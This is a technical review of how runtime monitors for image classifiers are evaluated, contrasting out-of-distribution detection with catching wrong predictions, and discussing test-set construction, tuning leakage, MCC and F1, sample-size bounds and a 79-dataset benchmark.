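If a monitor is meant to catch wrong predictions, the developer should also reconsider the data used to build it. Developers usually have no examples of unsafe inputs at that stage, so they fit the monitor to the training images and treat those images as safe. But classifiers make mistakes even on their training data. The ResNet-34 in the experiments by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those 127 images are safe examples for an OOD monitor, because they come from the training distribution, but an OMS monitor should reject them.

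A few such images can do a lot of harm to activation boxes, because a single outlier can stretch a box. When Guérin and colleagues projected the activations onto a two-dimensional map, many of the misclassified images lay far from the rest of their class, and boxes that included them were much larger.

They then built a simple version of the box monitor with and without the misclassified images and tested both across the 54 scenarios. Leaving those images out raised mean recall on errors from 0.75 to 0.77, a small improvement but consistent enough to be very unlikely to come from chance (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Mean precision rounded to 0.68 in both cases, but precision was significantly worse without the misclassified images (p = 0.0016). The paper therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that the monitor detects more errors without discarding additional valid predictions.

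The step takes almost no extra work, and others already use it. Henzinger and colleagues built their original boxes this way, and Dario and colleagues did the same for a runway detector. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also treats errors as what a monitor should detect, and cites misclassified training images as one sign that "in-distribution" does not mean "safe".

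### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

The most serious objection is that a classifier can predict the correct label by coincidence. Anthony and colleagues argue that this can happen when a shift hides or removes the visual evidence that the task requires, and they want a monitor to reject such a prediction even if it is correct.

Suppose a strip of tape covers a skin lesion, and the classifier has to choose between malignant and benign. If the two are equally common, it will be right about half the time. Under the OMS target, about half of the monitor's rejections of such images count as false alarms, although no doctor should rely on any of these predictions. The monitor also can't meet this target, because nothing in the images distinguishes the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

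This objection works for images with no usable evidence, but it is much weaker for mild shifts, such as a brightness factor of 2, where the ResNet-34 was right far more often than chance would explain. An evaluator could answer the objection by counting every prediction on images without usable evidence as wrong, as with novel classes, and scoring the rest on actual errors. Someone would then have to judge which images lack usable evidence, which brings back some of the ambiguity that the OMS target was meant to avoid.

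Developers may also want to refuse an input for reasons unrelated to whether the label is right. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* mentions a definition of OOD detection as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For instance, a hospital might not want automatic diagnoses for images from a scanner it has never approved, even if most of the diagnoses would be correct. An evaluation that only counts wrong predictions cannot measure whether a monitor enforces that policy.

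When OOD images come from novel classes, the classifier's prediction is wrong for every one of them, so a monitor should reject them all whether its target is unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions. Such a test is also easy to set up, because the evaluator only needs to know which dataset each image came from. However, the test counts it as a false alarm when a monitor rejects a misclassified in-distribution image, even though the monitor has stopped an error.

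Another objection to counting errors is that it requires labelled images, which don't exist for conditions that have not occurred yet. A monitor that catches most errors in fog may be useless in smoke. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs doesn't require the developer to foresee how the classifier will fail, which is a good reason to install one. That is a weaker reason to score monitors on OOD detection, because an OOD test also contains only the unfamiliar images that somebody thought to collect.

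The last argument is that a monitor relying on the classifier's activations can fail together with the classifier, since whatever corrupts the activations affects both. A monitor that examines only the input avoids this. Dario and colleagues tested the idea on a network that locates runways in images of landing approaches, a task closer to object detection than to classification. They compared activation boxes with their check of brightness and other simple image properties.

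On images with the heaviest noise, the network failed 82% of the time. The input check caught all of those failures, and the activation boxes caught about 6% of them. However, the paper's figures imply that the input check rejected every one of these images, including those the network classified correctly. It also rejected nearly every image with the lightest noise, although the network was still right on 68% of them.

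When the input check rejects only some of the images, it does about as well as rejecting images at random. On the uncorrupted test images, the network was wrong on about 21% of the images the check rejected and on 20% of all images. In light fog, the figures were 22% and 24%. For the activation boxes, the network was wrong on about 38% of the rejected images without corruption and 40% in light fog. The input check can detect conditions in which the network is likely to fail, but within a given condition it hardly distinguishes correct predictions from wrong ones.

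These results support using an input check alongside other monitors, but not scoring it on OOD detection. Dario and colleagues scored every monitor by the errors it caught and the correct predictions it rejected. Three of the four researchers who wrote the 2022 paper by Guérin and colleagues also worked on the paper by Dario and colleagues.

### Do OOD detectors measure unfamiliarity at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the same research for a different reason. They accept that detecting OOD inputs can be a sensible goal but argue that a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes is the wrong tool for it, because methods that rely on one don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Feature-based methods such as the Mahalanobis score measure whether the image's activations are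 far from those seen in training, while uncertainty-based methods such as the maximum softmax probability measure whether the classifier is uncertain which of its labels applies.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). When they gave it photographs of dogs, the activations overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, so the training did not require it to learn the difference between cats and dogs, even though the two are not especially hard to tell apart.

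A classifier can be confident on unfamiliar inputs and uncertain on familiar ones. When a small network trained on cars and trucks was shown dogs, it labelled them as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and the classifier is rightly uncertain. Uncertainty scores separated those photographs from novel-class images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD datasets. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of the in-distribution images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

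Li and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem. To estimate the best result any feature-based method could achieve, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of both in-distribution and OOD images. A real developer could not do this without having the OOD images in advance. Even for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a hard set of novel classes. They call this shortfall irreducible, which goes a little too far, because a linear classifier can find only flat boundaries and a more flexible one might do better. Their more practical finding is that existing methods did not reach even this limit.

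Some popular remedies have drawbacks. Ensembles and similar methods estimate how uncertain the network's weights are, and that uncertainty shrinks as the developer adds in-distribution data, even though the classifier may still encounter unfamiliar images. Another remedy trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outlier images. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved the detection of most novel-class datasets but cut accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.

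### Where the two critiques agree and differ

Guérin et al. and Li et al. both distinguish between unfamiliar inputs, uncertain predictions and wrong predictions. Both also object to rejecting every input that shows covariate shift. Li et al. would often prefer a classifier that can handle noisy images, or images from another hospital, to a monitor that flags them.

Guérin and colleagues keep the existing detectors but change what they are meant to detect. Li and colleagues keep OOD detection as a separate goal and want new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

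As a result, they can judge the same alarm differently. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong label, with low confidence, to an ordinary photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mug and a lamp on it. If a monitor rejects the prediction, Li and colleagues count a mistake because the photograph is in-distribution, while Guérin and colleagues count a success because the label is wrong. Some of the evidence that confidence is a poor OOD detector may therefore be evidence that it is a useful error detector. *TrustLoRA* cites a supporting finding by Cen and colleagues that the uncertainty of misclassified images resembles that of novel classes much more than that of correctly classified images. This similarity makes it harder to separate misclassified images from novel classes, but it helps a monitor that should reject both.

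The dog that the network confidently labels as a truck is a failure under either target. An OMS test would count the missed error, but changing how the monitor is scored doesn't give it the information it lacks. That information has to come from outside the classifier. A simple input check would not provide it, because a dog photographed in daylight can have normal brightness and saturation.

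## How test sets for monitors are built

Evaluators can use the same test images for OOD and OMS detection, as Ferreira and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey. They start with the classifier's own test split and then have to find or make images that might cause errors. Each method of finding or making these images can make a monitor look better or worse than it is.

### A second dataset with other classes

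The easiest way to get images of novel classes is to take them from another dataset, such as the house numbers in SVHN for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. These images need no labels, because every prediction the classifier makes on them is wrong.

That is only true if the two datasets have no classes in common, but they often share some. *ICONIC-444* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of overlap. In categorical overlap, a supposedly new class is the same as a known one or part of it, as with "hayfield" and "hay". In incidental overlap, the picture happens to contain a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

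Even a small overlap between the test images and the known classes can greatly inflate the measured miss rate. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of truly novel images, but one in ten of the test images shows a known class. If the monitor correctly accepts 95% of those, they are counted as misses, and the measured miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 95% = 18.5%, nearly twice the real one.

In a few widely used test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images contained objects from ImageNet's own classes, according to Balachandran's summary of the work behind NINCO in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026). NINCO is a set of 5,879 images that its makers inspected one by one to keep known objects out. Their paper, *In or Out?* (2023), reports that many detectors work better than people had thought when they are no longer marked wrong for accepting images that contain known objects.

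Annotators who check images by eye can miss classes that are present. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 474 ImageNet photographs that earlier annotators had marked as showing none of the thousand classes, and found one of those classes in 197 of them.

A second dataset also differs from the first in ways unrelated to its classes, such as resolution, compression and framing. A monitor that reacts to these differences can score very well and still miss a new kind of object photographed by the system's usual camera. Zhang and colleagues left two once-popular sets of resized images out of OpenOOD because obvious artefacts made detection trivial. They also included in each near-OOD group a set from the same source as the familiar images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for instance, come from one larger collection.

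Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the difference in source by using labelling mistakes in ImageNet's own validation split. They found 655 photographs of things outside the thousand classes, including one of a Denison barb, a small fish, that was labelled "electric ray". They then tested 21 detectors with one strong classifier on these photographs and on older test sets, setting each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images.

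| Unfamiliar test images | Number | Share accepted, with the best detector for that set |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

The missing shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People had already mistaken these 655 objects for ImageNet classes, so the images are unusually hard. Every figure in the table is also somewhat optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set by its results on that set.

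### Holding out classes

An evaluator can also split a single dataset, for example by training a classifier on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as novel. Both groups of images come from the same source, so the test measures how the monitor responds to new classes when the images' general appearance changes little.

One drawback is that the evaluator has to train a new classifier with fewer classes, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier the developer wants to deploy. Zhang and colleagues object that such small tasks don't represent real use well. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of classes. Cats are much harder to detect as a held-out class if the classifier was trained on dogs than if it was trained only on vehicles.

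The held-out class must also be missing from all the data used to build the classifier and the monitor. In a test Balachandran describes, a scanned-document classifier's training data contained memos, even though the test treated memos as unfamiliar. One detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, because it correctly scored the memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector's AUROC was 0.911.

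Balachandran suggests a way to check whether the held-out class leaked into the training data without retraining the network. The evaluator trains a linear classifier on labeled examples to separate the held-out class from the others. If it succeeds almost perfectly while all the ordinary detectors do badly, the class has probably leaked. In a trial on settings known to be leaked or clean, the check flagged 18 of the 20 leaked settings and 1 of the 32 clean ones.

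### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

To test covariate shift, evaluators usually damage ordinary test images. The 2025 survey compares this to fault injection, the engineering practice behind the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues. ImageNet-C, a standard collection, contains 75 damaged versions of each photograph, made by applying 15 types of corruption, including noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Each version keeps the original's label. Evaluators can see how the monitor's decisions change as one type of corruption gets worse.

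The copied label is only right while the object is still recognisable, which was already doubtful for the brightest dog in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Some changes turn one class into another. If a handwritten 6 is rotated by 180 degrees, a classifier that answers "9" is arguably right, but the test records an error and counts a miss against a monitor that accepts the answer. People should therefore look at a sample of images from each type and severity of change before using the labels.

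Other datasets contain real images that differ from the training data without artificial damage. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 mislabelled them, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar classes, and ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions and places. These datasets come closer to the variety of real conditions, but many things change at once, so a bad result doesn't identify the cause. ImageNet-A is also a poor guide to how often errors occur, because a ResNet-50 mislabels nearly all of its photographs, and a monitor for that classifier could reject every one and nearly always be right.

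A monitor that handles corruptions well may do badly on natural shifts. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, built an error detector that combines the maximum softmax probability with a measure of how unusual an image's activations are. They tested two versions of this measure, one that compares the image with all the training images and one that compares it only with those of the predicted class. On the synthetic corruptions in ImageNet-C, the simpler comparison with all images was good enough, so a test on that set alone would have given little reason to prefer the class-based version. On the natural images in ImageNet-A, the class-based version helped every network, while the simpler one helped less than it had on corruptions and made the combined score worse than the maximum softmax probability alone for one network.

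Zhang and colleagues count shifted images as in-distribution, so OpenOOD has "full-spectrum" tests, which add ImageNet-R, a sample of ImageNet-C and a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs to the familiar images that a detector should accept. In these tests, the AUROC of most methods on near-OOD images fell by more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors are too sensitive to changes in appearance, but classifier errors also explain part of the drop. The paper's ResNet-50 labels just 54% of this larger familiar set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary images. Rejecting the misclassified images lowers a monitor's score here, although it would raise the score in an OMS test.

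### Attacks and searches for failures

Adversarial tests measure how well the monitor handles deliberate attacks, which random noise can't do. But a test that attacks only the classifier may overstate the monitor's performance, because an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to fool both. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can easily defeat existing OOD detectors as well. Each attack also targets a particular network, so a developer who replaces the classifier has to generate the images again.

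Evaluators can search for accidental failures in a similar way. *SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2023) combines 175 image perturbations from 15 categories, such as smoke and condensation on the lens. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so it uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of combinations, keeps the more promising ones, mixes and alters them, and repeats. The tool then applies the selected combinations to every frame of a simulated drive and records the hazards that follow. *SiMOOD* reports that this finds a set of hazards at least ten times faster.

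Testing one perturbation at a time would not have revealed some of these hazards. In one case, the system detected a pedestrian under each of two perturbations alone but failed when they were combined, even at lower intensity. Applying the perturbations in a different order also changed the image slightly.

SiMOOD searches for conditions that endanger the vehicle, which are not necessarily conditions in which a monitor misses an error. To find missed errors, an evaluator would have to change the search to favour cases where the monitor accepts a wrong prediction. Any such search can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't measure how common the weakness is, because it collects failures deliberately. A search that finds nothing may have stopped too early or covered too little. The SiMOOD experiments used a single object detector and variations on one fixed scenario.

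### When test images have already helped with tuning

Most monitors have settings that a developer must choose. If the developer chooses them by trying several values on the test images, the final score is too high, because the settings fit those particular images. Zhang and colleagues found this practice in several earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score.

OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside separate validation images for tuning. For CIFAR-10, it uses 1,000 ordinary images from the test split and 1,000 unfamiliar images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that are left out of the final test. But the final test includes the other Tiny ImageNet classes, so a setting that suits the look of that dataset still has an advantage.

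Some methods also train the classifier on a collection of outlier images, which causes a similar problem. In OpenOOD's first version, those outliers included classes from the test set, so the network had already learned the "unknown" classes and detection became ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 removed the shared classes, but outliers that resemble the test images can still raise a method's score. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a method named outlier exposure had the highest AUROC on near-OOD images, 88%. On far-OOD images it scored 81%, and several methods that use no outliers did better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the resemblance between the outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

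Shin and Kim avoided the problem by choosing every setting using only ordinary ImageNet images. This is a stricter test of how a monitor handles conditions nobody prepared for. Developers who know that their system will operate in fog may still reasonably tune on foggy images, as long as they don't present the result as evidence about unforeseen conditions.

### What Monitizer and OpenOOD automate

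Software such as OpenOOD, which is mainly a fixed set of tests for comparing published methods, can do much of this work. A researcher supplies a classifier and a detector, and OpenOOD downloads the standard datasets, applies the same splits for everyone and computes the scores. Its public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), lists six benchmarks and 40 methods.

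*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool with 19 monitors for engineers who have their own network and images. The tool needs only a network and a familiar dataset to start. It generates unfamiliar images from that dataset by changing brightness, contrast or rotation, adding blur or noise, or running a simple attack. Users can add images from other datasets, but they have to check for overlap themselves. The paper gives the example of a picture from a road sign collection that a CIFAR-10 classifier could correctly label "truck".

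To tune a monitor, the user states a goal, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while still accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. Monitizer then tries settings chosen at random, from a regular grid, or by gradient descent, which changes them step by step in the direction that improves the result. It scores each candidate on validation images and keeps the best one for the final test. If the user wants to detect several kinds of image, Monitizer repeats the search with different weights for each kind and shows the trade-offs.

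The validation images differ from the test images but can show the same kind of change. A monitor tuned on blurred images and tested on other blurred images may therefore do well without being any better at detecting, say, glare. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD can search for good monitor settings on its validation images, although Azeem and colleagues write that OpenOOD can't tune monitors. The search is off by default, according to the project page.

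Monitizer reports results separately for each kind of image. The table gives the AUROC (in per cent) for three of its monitors on a network trained on handwritten digits. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients as its score.

| Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | Mahalanobis score | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 89 | 62 | 61 |
| Digits with more contrast | 20 | 64 | 46 |
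| Digits with inverted colours | 0 | 100 | 56 |
| Rotated digits | 79 | 69 | 62 |
| Japanese characters | 84 | 98 | 82 |

GradNorm was the best monitor on noise, yet it rated almost every colour-inverted digit as less suspicious than the ordinary digits. An average over the five rows would hide this failure and would depend on which rows the evaluator chose to include.

Automatic tuning can also produce an unfair comparison. In another experiment, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors to detect CIFAR-10 pictures while accepting at least 70% of the digits. After tuning, the monitor that models activations with Gaussian distributions accepted close to 70% of the digits, while the others accepted more. The Gaussian monitor also detected the most CIFAR-10 pictures, but a monitor that rejects more images of every kind would be expected to detect more of them.

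### Results hold for the mix of images tested

Precision depends on how common errors are, as the first section showed with an example. If e is the share of predictions that are wrong, the general formula is

precision = recall × e / [recall × e + false positive rate × (1 − e)]

The table applies it to a monitor that always catches 90% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct predictions.

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Precision | False alarms per justified alarm |
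|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 55.5 |

The monitor is the same in every row. For half of its alarms to be justified in the last row, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.09%. Many test sets are close to the top row, while a useful classifier on a road is hopefully nearer the bottom.

In practice, recall also changes with the mix of errors, as it did for the perfect OOD detector. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the errors on novel classes but only 40% of those on ordinary images. Its overall recall is 89.5% in a test where nine in ten errors come from novel classes, but 45.5% in a deployment where nine in ten come from ordinary images.

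If evaluators report each kind of error separately, readers who can estimate how often each kind occurs can recalculate the total for their own conditions. The 2025 survey recommends choosing the kinds from a safety analysis of the application, so that the tests include every threat the analysis identifies. Existing datasets rarely match that list of threats. For example, the monitor of a drone that flies over snow needs to be tested on pictures of snow, even if it has passed tests on textures and house numbers.

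### How many errors a test needs

An ordinary miss rate has some sampling error even when the test set is perfectly representative, because the number of images is limited. With n independent images, the standard error is at most 1/(2√n), or about 2 percentage points for the 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues used. The 95% margin is therefore less than 4 points either way, which is small compared with the differences between their test sets.

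Safety engineers care more about monitors that miss very little, and there a different calculation is useful. Suppose the monitor catches all n errors in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the errors are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a monitor catches all 300 errors in a test, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, because a monitor with a 1% miss rate would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 300. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To support a bound of 0.1%, the monitor must catch about 3,000 errors without a miss.

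The n in this formula is the number of classifier errors, not the number of test images. If a classifier is wrong 1% of the time, collecting 300 errors takes about 30,000 labeled images, and a more accurate classifier requires even more. Adding corrupted or novel-class images produces errors faster, but the bound then applies to the new mix of images.

Monitizer's confidence interval doesn't show the uncertainty in a result with no misses. The formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], where p̂ is the measured rate. If p̂ is zero, the interval runs from 0% to 0% regardless of whether the test had three errors or 3,000.

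All these formulas assume that images are independent, but frames from one video are not. At 30 frames per second, a car that approaches a stop sign for ten seconds records 300 pictures of the same sign, in the same light, with the same dirt on the lens. If the classifier misreads the sign throughout and the monitor catches the error in one frame, it will probably catch it in most of the others. Catching all 300 errors is therefore closer to one success than to 300, and it provides almost no evidence about how well the monitor will work on other signs.

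Several clips are better than one, but the number of frames still overstates the number of independent samples. A standard approximation from survey sampling gives the effective sample size as n / [1 + (m − 1)r], where n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per clip, and r is the correlation between results within a clip. With ten clips of 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate is above 20% instead of 1%. The 75 corrupted versions of a single ImageNet photograph are not independent samples either.

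It is safer to count each encounter with a sign once, and as a miss if the monitor accepts a wrong label at any point that matters for the vehicle's decision. The evaluator should also keep all frames of a clip together when dividing images between tuning and testing, so that nearly identical pictures don't end up in both sets.

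## Scoring each alarm for both tasks: the 79-dataset benchmark

In a 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues ran three monitors on 79 test sets that covered all five kinds of image described earlier, from novel classes to adversarial attacks. They scored each monitor twice, once for detecting unfamiliar images and once for stopping wrong predictions, and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than one that raises alarms at random. The papers that introduced these methods had reported good results. There is evidence that the methods work mainly in the tests their inventors chose, and also that something about the benchmark lowered their scores.

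### A method borrowed from fault injection

Fault-tolerant computers are designed to keep working when a component fails. Real failures are too rare to wait for, so engineers test these computers by causing faults on purpose. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes such a test with four sets: faults, activations, readouts and measures (FARM). The 2021 benchmark, which Jean Arlat co-wrote, applies the same scheme to images.

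| Set | In a computer | In the image benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | The faults that the tester injects | Novel classes, snow, noise, dead sensors, attacks |
| Activations | The data that the system processes during the test | A stream of images that simulates a camera |
| Readouts | Records of how the system behaved | The classifier's label and the monitor's decision for each image |
| Measures | Statistics computed from the readouts | MCC, F1, error rates, added time and memory |

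The 1993 paper distinguishes a fault from the error it may cause. An injected fault sometimes has no effect, for instance because the program never uses the broken part. Arlat and colleagues exclude such experiments when they measure how well the system handles errors rather than faults. In image classification, snow on a stop sign is a fault and a wrong label is an error. If the classifier still labels the sign correctly, a monitor that rejects the label has detected the fault but has not prevented an error.

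The older method's faults and activations are harder to carry over. Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling both from those the system is expected to meet, to keep the results unbiased, but nobody knows how often a car's camera will meet each of the 79 conditions. The benchmark can therefore expose weaknesses, but the share of test sets on which a monitor fails is not an estimate of how often it would fail on the road.

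Arlat and colleagues also treat success as a function of time, C(t), the probability that the system has responded correctly within time t of the fault. Scores that count images one by one don't measure timing. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm on half of the frames in which a classifier misreads a sign gets the same scores whether those are the first frames, when the car has time to react, or the last, when it may not.

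### Two verdicts on every decision

An image is either in-distribution or OOD, the classifier labels it correctly or wrongly, and the monitor accepts or rejects the label, which makes eight cases. The table gives each case's verdict for both tasks, and the last column gives the number of images from the invented example.

| Image | Label | Monitor | Verdict for OOD detection | Verdict for avoiding a wrong output | Images |
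|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Correct | Accepts | True negative | True negative | 684 |
| ID | Correct | Rejects | False positive | False positive | 36 |
| ID | Wrong | Accepts | True negative | False negative | 48 |
| ID | Wrong | Rejects | False positive | True positive | 32 |
| OOD | Correct | Accepts | False negative | True negative | 48 |
| OOD | Correct | Rejects | True positive | False positive | 72 |
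| OOD | Wrong | Accepts | False negative | False negative | 12 |
| OOD | Wrong | Rejects | True positive | True positive | 68 |

The verdicts differ in the four middle rows, which hold 200 of the 1,000 images. For novel classes, the two rows for OOD images that the classifier labels correctly are empty, so the two tasks differ only in how they treat mistakes on ordinary images. The same should hold for an all-black picture. But if the file still carries the original photograph's label, a lucky guess would count as a correct prediction, and rejecting the picture would count as a false alarm.

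Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work, since the readouts already contain everything needed. It also shows why a monitor failed. A monitor that scores well on OOD detection but badly on errors is probably reacting to changes that the classifier can handle. If it scores badly on both, it is not picking up either signal, at least at the chosen threshold.

### F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

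A single figure is convenient for comparing monitors on 79 test sets. Precision and recall each cover only half of the problem, so evaluators often combine them into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The harmonic mean is close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a monitor can't make up for very low precision with perfect recall. F1 ranges from 0 to 1. The formula omits true negatives, so correctly accepted predictions don't count toward the score.

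The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists of zeros and ones, one marking which predictions should have been rejected and the other marking which ones the monitor did reject. A value of 1 means that every decision was right, −1 that every decision was wrong, and 0 that the monitor's decisions were uncorrelated with the correct ones.

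For OOD detection in the invented example, the 140 rejected shifted images are true positives, the 68 rejected ID images are false positives, and the monitor missed 60 shifted images and accepted 732 ID ones. That gives

MCC = (140 × 732 − 68 × 60) / √(208 × 200 × 800 × 792) = 98,400 / 162,351 ≈ 0.61

The second column of the next table repeats the calculation with the classifier's errors as the positives.

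| | OOD detection | Avoiding wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 140 | 100 |
| False positives | 68 | 108 |
| False negatives | 60 | 60 |
| True negatives | 732 | 732 |
| Recall | 70% | 63% |
| Precision | 67% | 48% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The monitor raised the same 208 alarms in both columns. In 72 of them, the image was shifted but the classifier labeled it correctly, so they count as successes in the first column and false alarms in the second. Another 32 were for misclassified ID images, so they count as false alarms in the first column and successes in the second. The net loss of 40 justified alarms and the change in the number of positives together account for the drop in MCC from 0.61 to 0.45.

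The formula for MCC can be rearranged to show what zero means. If s is the share of predictions that deserve rejection and a is the share that the monitor rejects, then

MCC = (recall − false positive rate) × √[s(1 − s) / (a(1 − a))]

MCC is therefore zero exactly when the monitor rejects good and bad predictions at the same rate. A monitor that rejects predictions at random does this on average, whether it rejects 5%, 50% or 90% of them. F1 has no such fixed reference point. A monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of the predictions should be rejected, 0.67 if half should, and 0.95 if nine in ten should.

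MCC is undefined for a monitor that rejects everything, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) replace the zeros in the confusion matrix with a tiny number and let it approach zero. MCC then tends to 0, so a monitor that always gives the same answer is scored as equivalent to random guessing.

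A monitor's MCC depends on the share of bad predictions in the test set, because s appears in the rearranged formula. The monitor from the first section, which catches 80% of bad predictions and rejects 10% of good ones, has an MCC of 0.70 if half of the predictions are bad and 0.23 if one in a hundred is. MCC values from test sets with different shares of bad predictions are therefore not comparable. Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over F1 and accuracy for all two-class problems and describe it as unaffected by class imbalance. That description is too strong for monitors, although MCC doesn't reward a monitor for always giving the more common answer.

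F1 also changes when an evaluator swaps the positive and negative classes, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* explains. If the ID images were the positives in the example, the same decisions would give an F1 of 0.92 for OOD detection instead of 0.69. MCC would stay at 0.61, because exchanging TP with TN and FP with FN doesn't change the result of its formula. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, gives this symmetry as a reason to use MCC on imbalanced data.

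### Three monitors on a small network

The classifier in the benchmark is LeNet, a small convolutional network built in the 1990s to read handwritten digits. Ferreira and colleagues trained it on three datasets: GTSRB, which contains German road signs in 43 classes; BTSC, which contains Belgian road signs in 62 classes; and CIFAR-10. They made or collected unfamiliar images for these datasets to produce the 79 test sets.

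The three monitors work at different points in the classification process. ALOOC, an adversarially learned one-class classifier, uses only the input. It trains an autoencoder against a second network that learns to distinguish reconstructed images from originals, and the second network's output is the monitoring score. Outside-the-Box (Henzinger et al.) checks the classifier's activations against the ranges recorded in training. ODIN slightly changes the input pixels and then uses the classifier's output.

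Ferreira and colleagues fixed the thresholds without using any OOD images. This is a realistic test because a developer who doesn't know what the system will encounter has to do the same. It also favours the monitors much less than the common practice of choosing the threshold that gives the best results on the test images.

### Mostly near zero

Most of the MCC values in the benchmark were close to zero, with exceptions such as 0.81 for heavy snow. On a test set split evenly between snowy and ordinary images, a monitor could reach 0.81 by rejecting about 90% of the snowy images and 10% of the others, which would make it a useful detector.

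With n independent images, a random monitor's MCC falls between −1.96/√n and 1.96/√n about 95% of the time. That is a margin of 0.06 for 1,000 images and 0.02 for 10,000. Three monitors on 79 test sets give 237 values for each task, so if all three monitors were random, about 12 of those values would fall outside the margin by chance. None would come close to 0.81, which is more than 25 standard errors from zero with 1,000 images.

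It is therefore fair to say that the monitors did no better than chance on most of the test sets, but on some they did. "Useless" would often be more accurate than "random", because a monitor can beat chance by too little to be of practical use. For example, an MCC of 0.05 on 10,000 images is too high to be luck but too low to justify installing the monitor.

The results on ordinary images should worry a developer more. On ID data, the traffic-sign system had an MCC of 0.96 without a monitor and between 0.50 and 0.64 with one. (MCC has a version for more than two classes, so it can also score a classifier's labels.) When a classifier is very accurate, a monitor has few wrong labels to catch and many correct ones it could reject by mistake. For example, if the classifier labels 96 of 100 signs correctly and the monitor rejects a random fifth of the predictions, it discards about 19 correct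 labels and, on average, less than one wrong label.

That loss comes in ordinary conditions, where most vehicles spend most of their time. If a system braked or handed over control at every rejection, it would do so constantly on a clear day. A good score on heavy snow might still justify using the monitor in a vehicle that often drives in it, but only if the developer could first reduce false alarms on ordinary signs.

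### Reading the critical difference diagram

Ferreira and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three monitors. They compared average ranks, as Demšar recommends, and the usual way to present such a comparison is a critical difference diagram. It places each method on a line at its average rank over all test sets. A bar connects methods whose ranks are too close for the Nemenyi test to separate. The smallest gap that counts as a difference is

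CD = q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)]

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of test sets and q is a constant from a table. For three methods at the usual 5% level, q is about 2.34. With 79 test sets the critical difference is 0.37, so one monitor could be separated from another if their average ranks were, say, 1.8 and 2.2.

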